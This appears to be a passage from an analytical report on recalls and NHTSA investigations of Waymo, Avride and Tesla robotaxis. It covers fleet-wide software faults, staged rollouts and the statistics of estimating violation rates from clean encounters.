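| The car recognised the scene but ranked something else higher | School buses, autumn 2025 | Waymo's recall report, which identifies the release that caused it |
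| One or both of these | Closed lanes in the Bay Area, May 2026 | Waymo's recall report, which leaves it open |
| The car recognised the hazard but responded too weakly | San Antonio flood | Waymo's recall report |
| The car moved once an instruction was out of sight | Police officer, May 2026 | News summaries of the recall |
| The map or closure data was out of date | Possibly Phoenix | Inferred from the remedy |
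| A person gave the wrong answer | School bus in Austin, January 2026 | Stored messages |

The evidence that stale maps contributed to these failures is indirect, since none of the three recall reports on buses, floods and construction zones lists them as a cause. But road authorities plan many closures in advance, and Waymo's remedy for freeways included better ways to identify planned closures, so missing data probably contributed in Phoenix. Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because a car with an old map should still recognise a sign marking the ramp as closed.

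Nearly all of these explanations come from Waymo, which has the logs. The school-bus explanation is the most convincing, because Waymo traced the failure to a particular software change and could compare the cars' behaviour before and after it. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether the freeway incidents in October and November came from an old fault that survived the June update or a new one that produced the same behaviour. Replaying the October incidents on the software from May and from June would help show which it was.

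### Avride and Tesla

In May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars from Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones, and hit stationary objects, including a dumpster. One person was slightly hurt. NHTSA wrote that the crashes might indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

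All the cars had a safety operator in the driving seat, but Jones (2026), in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes*, found only one crash in which the operator was recorded as trying to intervene. Avride responded that most of the cars were moving slowly and that other road users had set off many of the events (*Avride Autonomous Vehicle Crashes Investigated by Feds*). In August it recalled 223 vehicles because the software could change lanes or merge without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. This fault affects routine driving, whereas Waymo's cars mostly failed in unusual scenes.

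The case against Tesla is much less developed. In September, a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate whether Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports, three of them social media videos, and no crashes, and estimates that the petition concerns about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to open a formal investigation, according to Infobae's *Estados Unidos investiga si los robotaxis de Tesla superan el límite* (2026).

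Tesla could answer the allegation fairly easily, since its logs should contain each car's speed and position, and schools publish their hours. If the cars did speed, the possible causes would again include an unrecognised sign, an old map and a deliberate setting.

School zones, school-bus stop arms, traffic cones and an officer's raised hand all impose temporary rules. Waymo has had difficulty with three of these and Tesla may have difficulty with the other, so temporary rules could be a common weakness. NHTSA is also examining how Waymo's cars handle school-zone limits, as part of its Santa Monica investigation. Crashes during ordinary lane changes seem to be mainly a problem for Avride. This record doesn't establish that Tesla and Avride handle closed freeway lanes better than Waymo. Tesla's robotaxis have driven mostly on low-speed routes, so they have had few chances to fail at closed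 freeway lanes.

### The same fault in every car

If one Waymo misunderstands a row of cones, another with the same software is likely to make the same mistake, whereas a human driver probably won't repeat the previous driver's mistake. In its recall reports, Waymo therefore estimates that 100% of the recalled vehicles have the defect, even though only a few had been in the situation that exposes it.

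This is why the freeway incidents came in clusters. Waymo reported 13 in April and May and, if AutoSpies is right, another 11 in October and November. Of those 24, 18 seem to have happened on four days, presumably because several cars reached the same closure before anyone could warn the rest. A fleet monitor could limit repeat incidents by routing every other car away as soon as one entered a closed lane.

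Shared software also makes repairs quick. Waymo updated its whole fleet with the school-bus correction in 12 days and with the freeway correction in 13. The same process can spread a new fault just as fast. The release that caused the school-bus problem reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025, and the first known failure followed within about a week.

Developers can reduce this danger by giving a new release to a few cars first. If a fleet meets 5,000 stopped school buses a week (a number invented for illustration) and 5% of its cars get the release, those cars will meet about 250 buses in the first week. If the release makes them pass 1% of the buses illegally, there is a 92% chance of at least one violation that week, and the developer can withdraw the release before the other cars get it. If the rate is 0.1%, the chance is only 22%, so the fault will probably reach the whole fleet.

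Withdrawing a release has a drawback too, because the older version lacks the new one's other fixes. A correction can also create the opposite error. A car that always stays stopped for a school bus may do so even when an ambulance is behind it or the bus's stop arm has jammed. Waymo's freeway update raised the priority of construction zones over other hazards, so its engineers would have needed to check that cars didn't avoid cones by moving too close to a lorry.

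### How many clean encounters it takes

The quickest way to test a fix is to replay the incidents that exposed the fault and then simulate variations of them. These tests show whether the fix deals with the known cause, but not how often the cars will still fail on the road. Measuring that requires counting real encounters with similar situations.

The calculation resembles the one for miles without a death. If encounters are independent, the 95% upper bound is the violation rate *p* at which *n* clean encounters in a row would have only a 5% chance of happening:

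$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean encounters, the rate could still be as high as one violation in 1,000. For the invented fleet above, that would mean five violations a week, or about 180 in a school year of 36 weeks:

| Clean encounters | Highest rate still plausible | School weeks needed to collect them | Violations a week at that rate |
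|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 0.06 | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.6 | 5 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 | 0.5 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 60 | 0.05 |

The fleet would have 3,000 encounters with buses in three school days. Even if it handled all of them correctly, its cars might still be breaking the law every day or two on average over a longer period. One violation in those 3,000 encounters would raise the upper bound to about 0.16%.

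Showing that a correction helped takes far less evidence. If the cars previously failed at 1% of buses, 300 encounters without a violation are enough to show that the rate has fallen. Waymo's claim of a meaningful improvement could therefore be true despite the violation on 1 December. But the Austin district had asked for a guarantee that the cars would obey the law, which no number of encounters without a violation can provide.

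The formula also assumes that each encounter is a separate test, which is badly wrong on freeways. If 50 Waymos pass each of 60 construction zones correctly, the company has 3,000 clean encounters. But if cars with the same software nearly always do the same thing at the same cones, it has learned little more than it would from 60. The upper bound is then about 5% of closures, instead of 0.1%. The problem is smaller for school buses, because a bus stops in many places and the children behave differently each time, but a single awkward stop on a hill could still account for several violations.

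Software updates pose a similar problem because, strictly, the count restarts with every release, and the hypothetical fleet takes six weeks to collect 30,000 encounters. Engineers can instead run the recorded encounters through each new version overnight. This works quite well for a stopped school bus, because the recording stays valid as long as the car doesn't move.

Undetected violations matter most for judging Waymo's statement that it has had no citations since March. A citation requires someone to notice the violation, identify the car and contact the police. If only a share *d* of violations leads to a citation, the upper bound becomes

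$$p \approx \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

If one violation in five leads to a citation, the true violation rate over 3,000 encounters could be as high as one in 200. Almost no violations in Austin led to citations (*d* was close to zero) before the school district reviewed its recordings in the autumn of 2025, so the cars would have appeared to behave perfectly if judged by citations alone.

Waymo hasn't said how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since March, and schools were closed for part of that time. The Austin school district could supply much of the missing information by searching its stop-arm videos for every Waymo, including those that waited.
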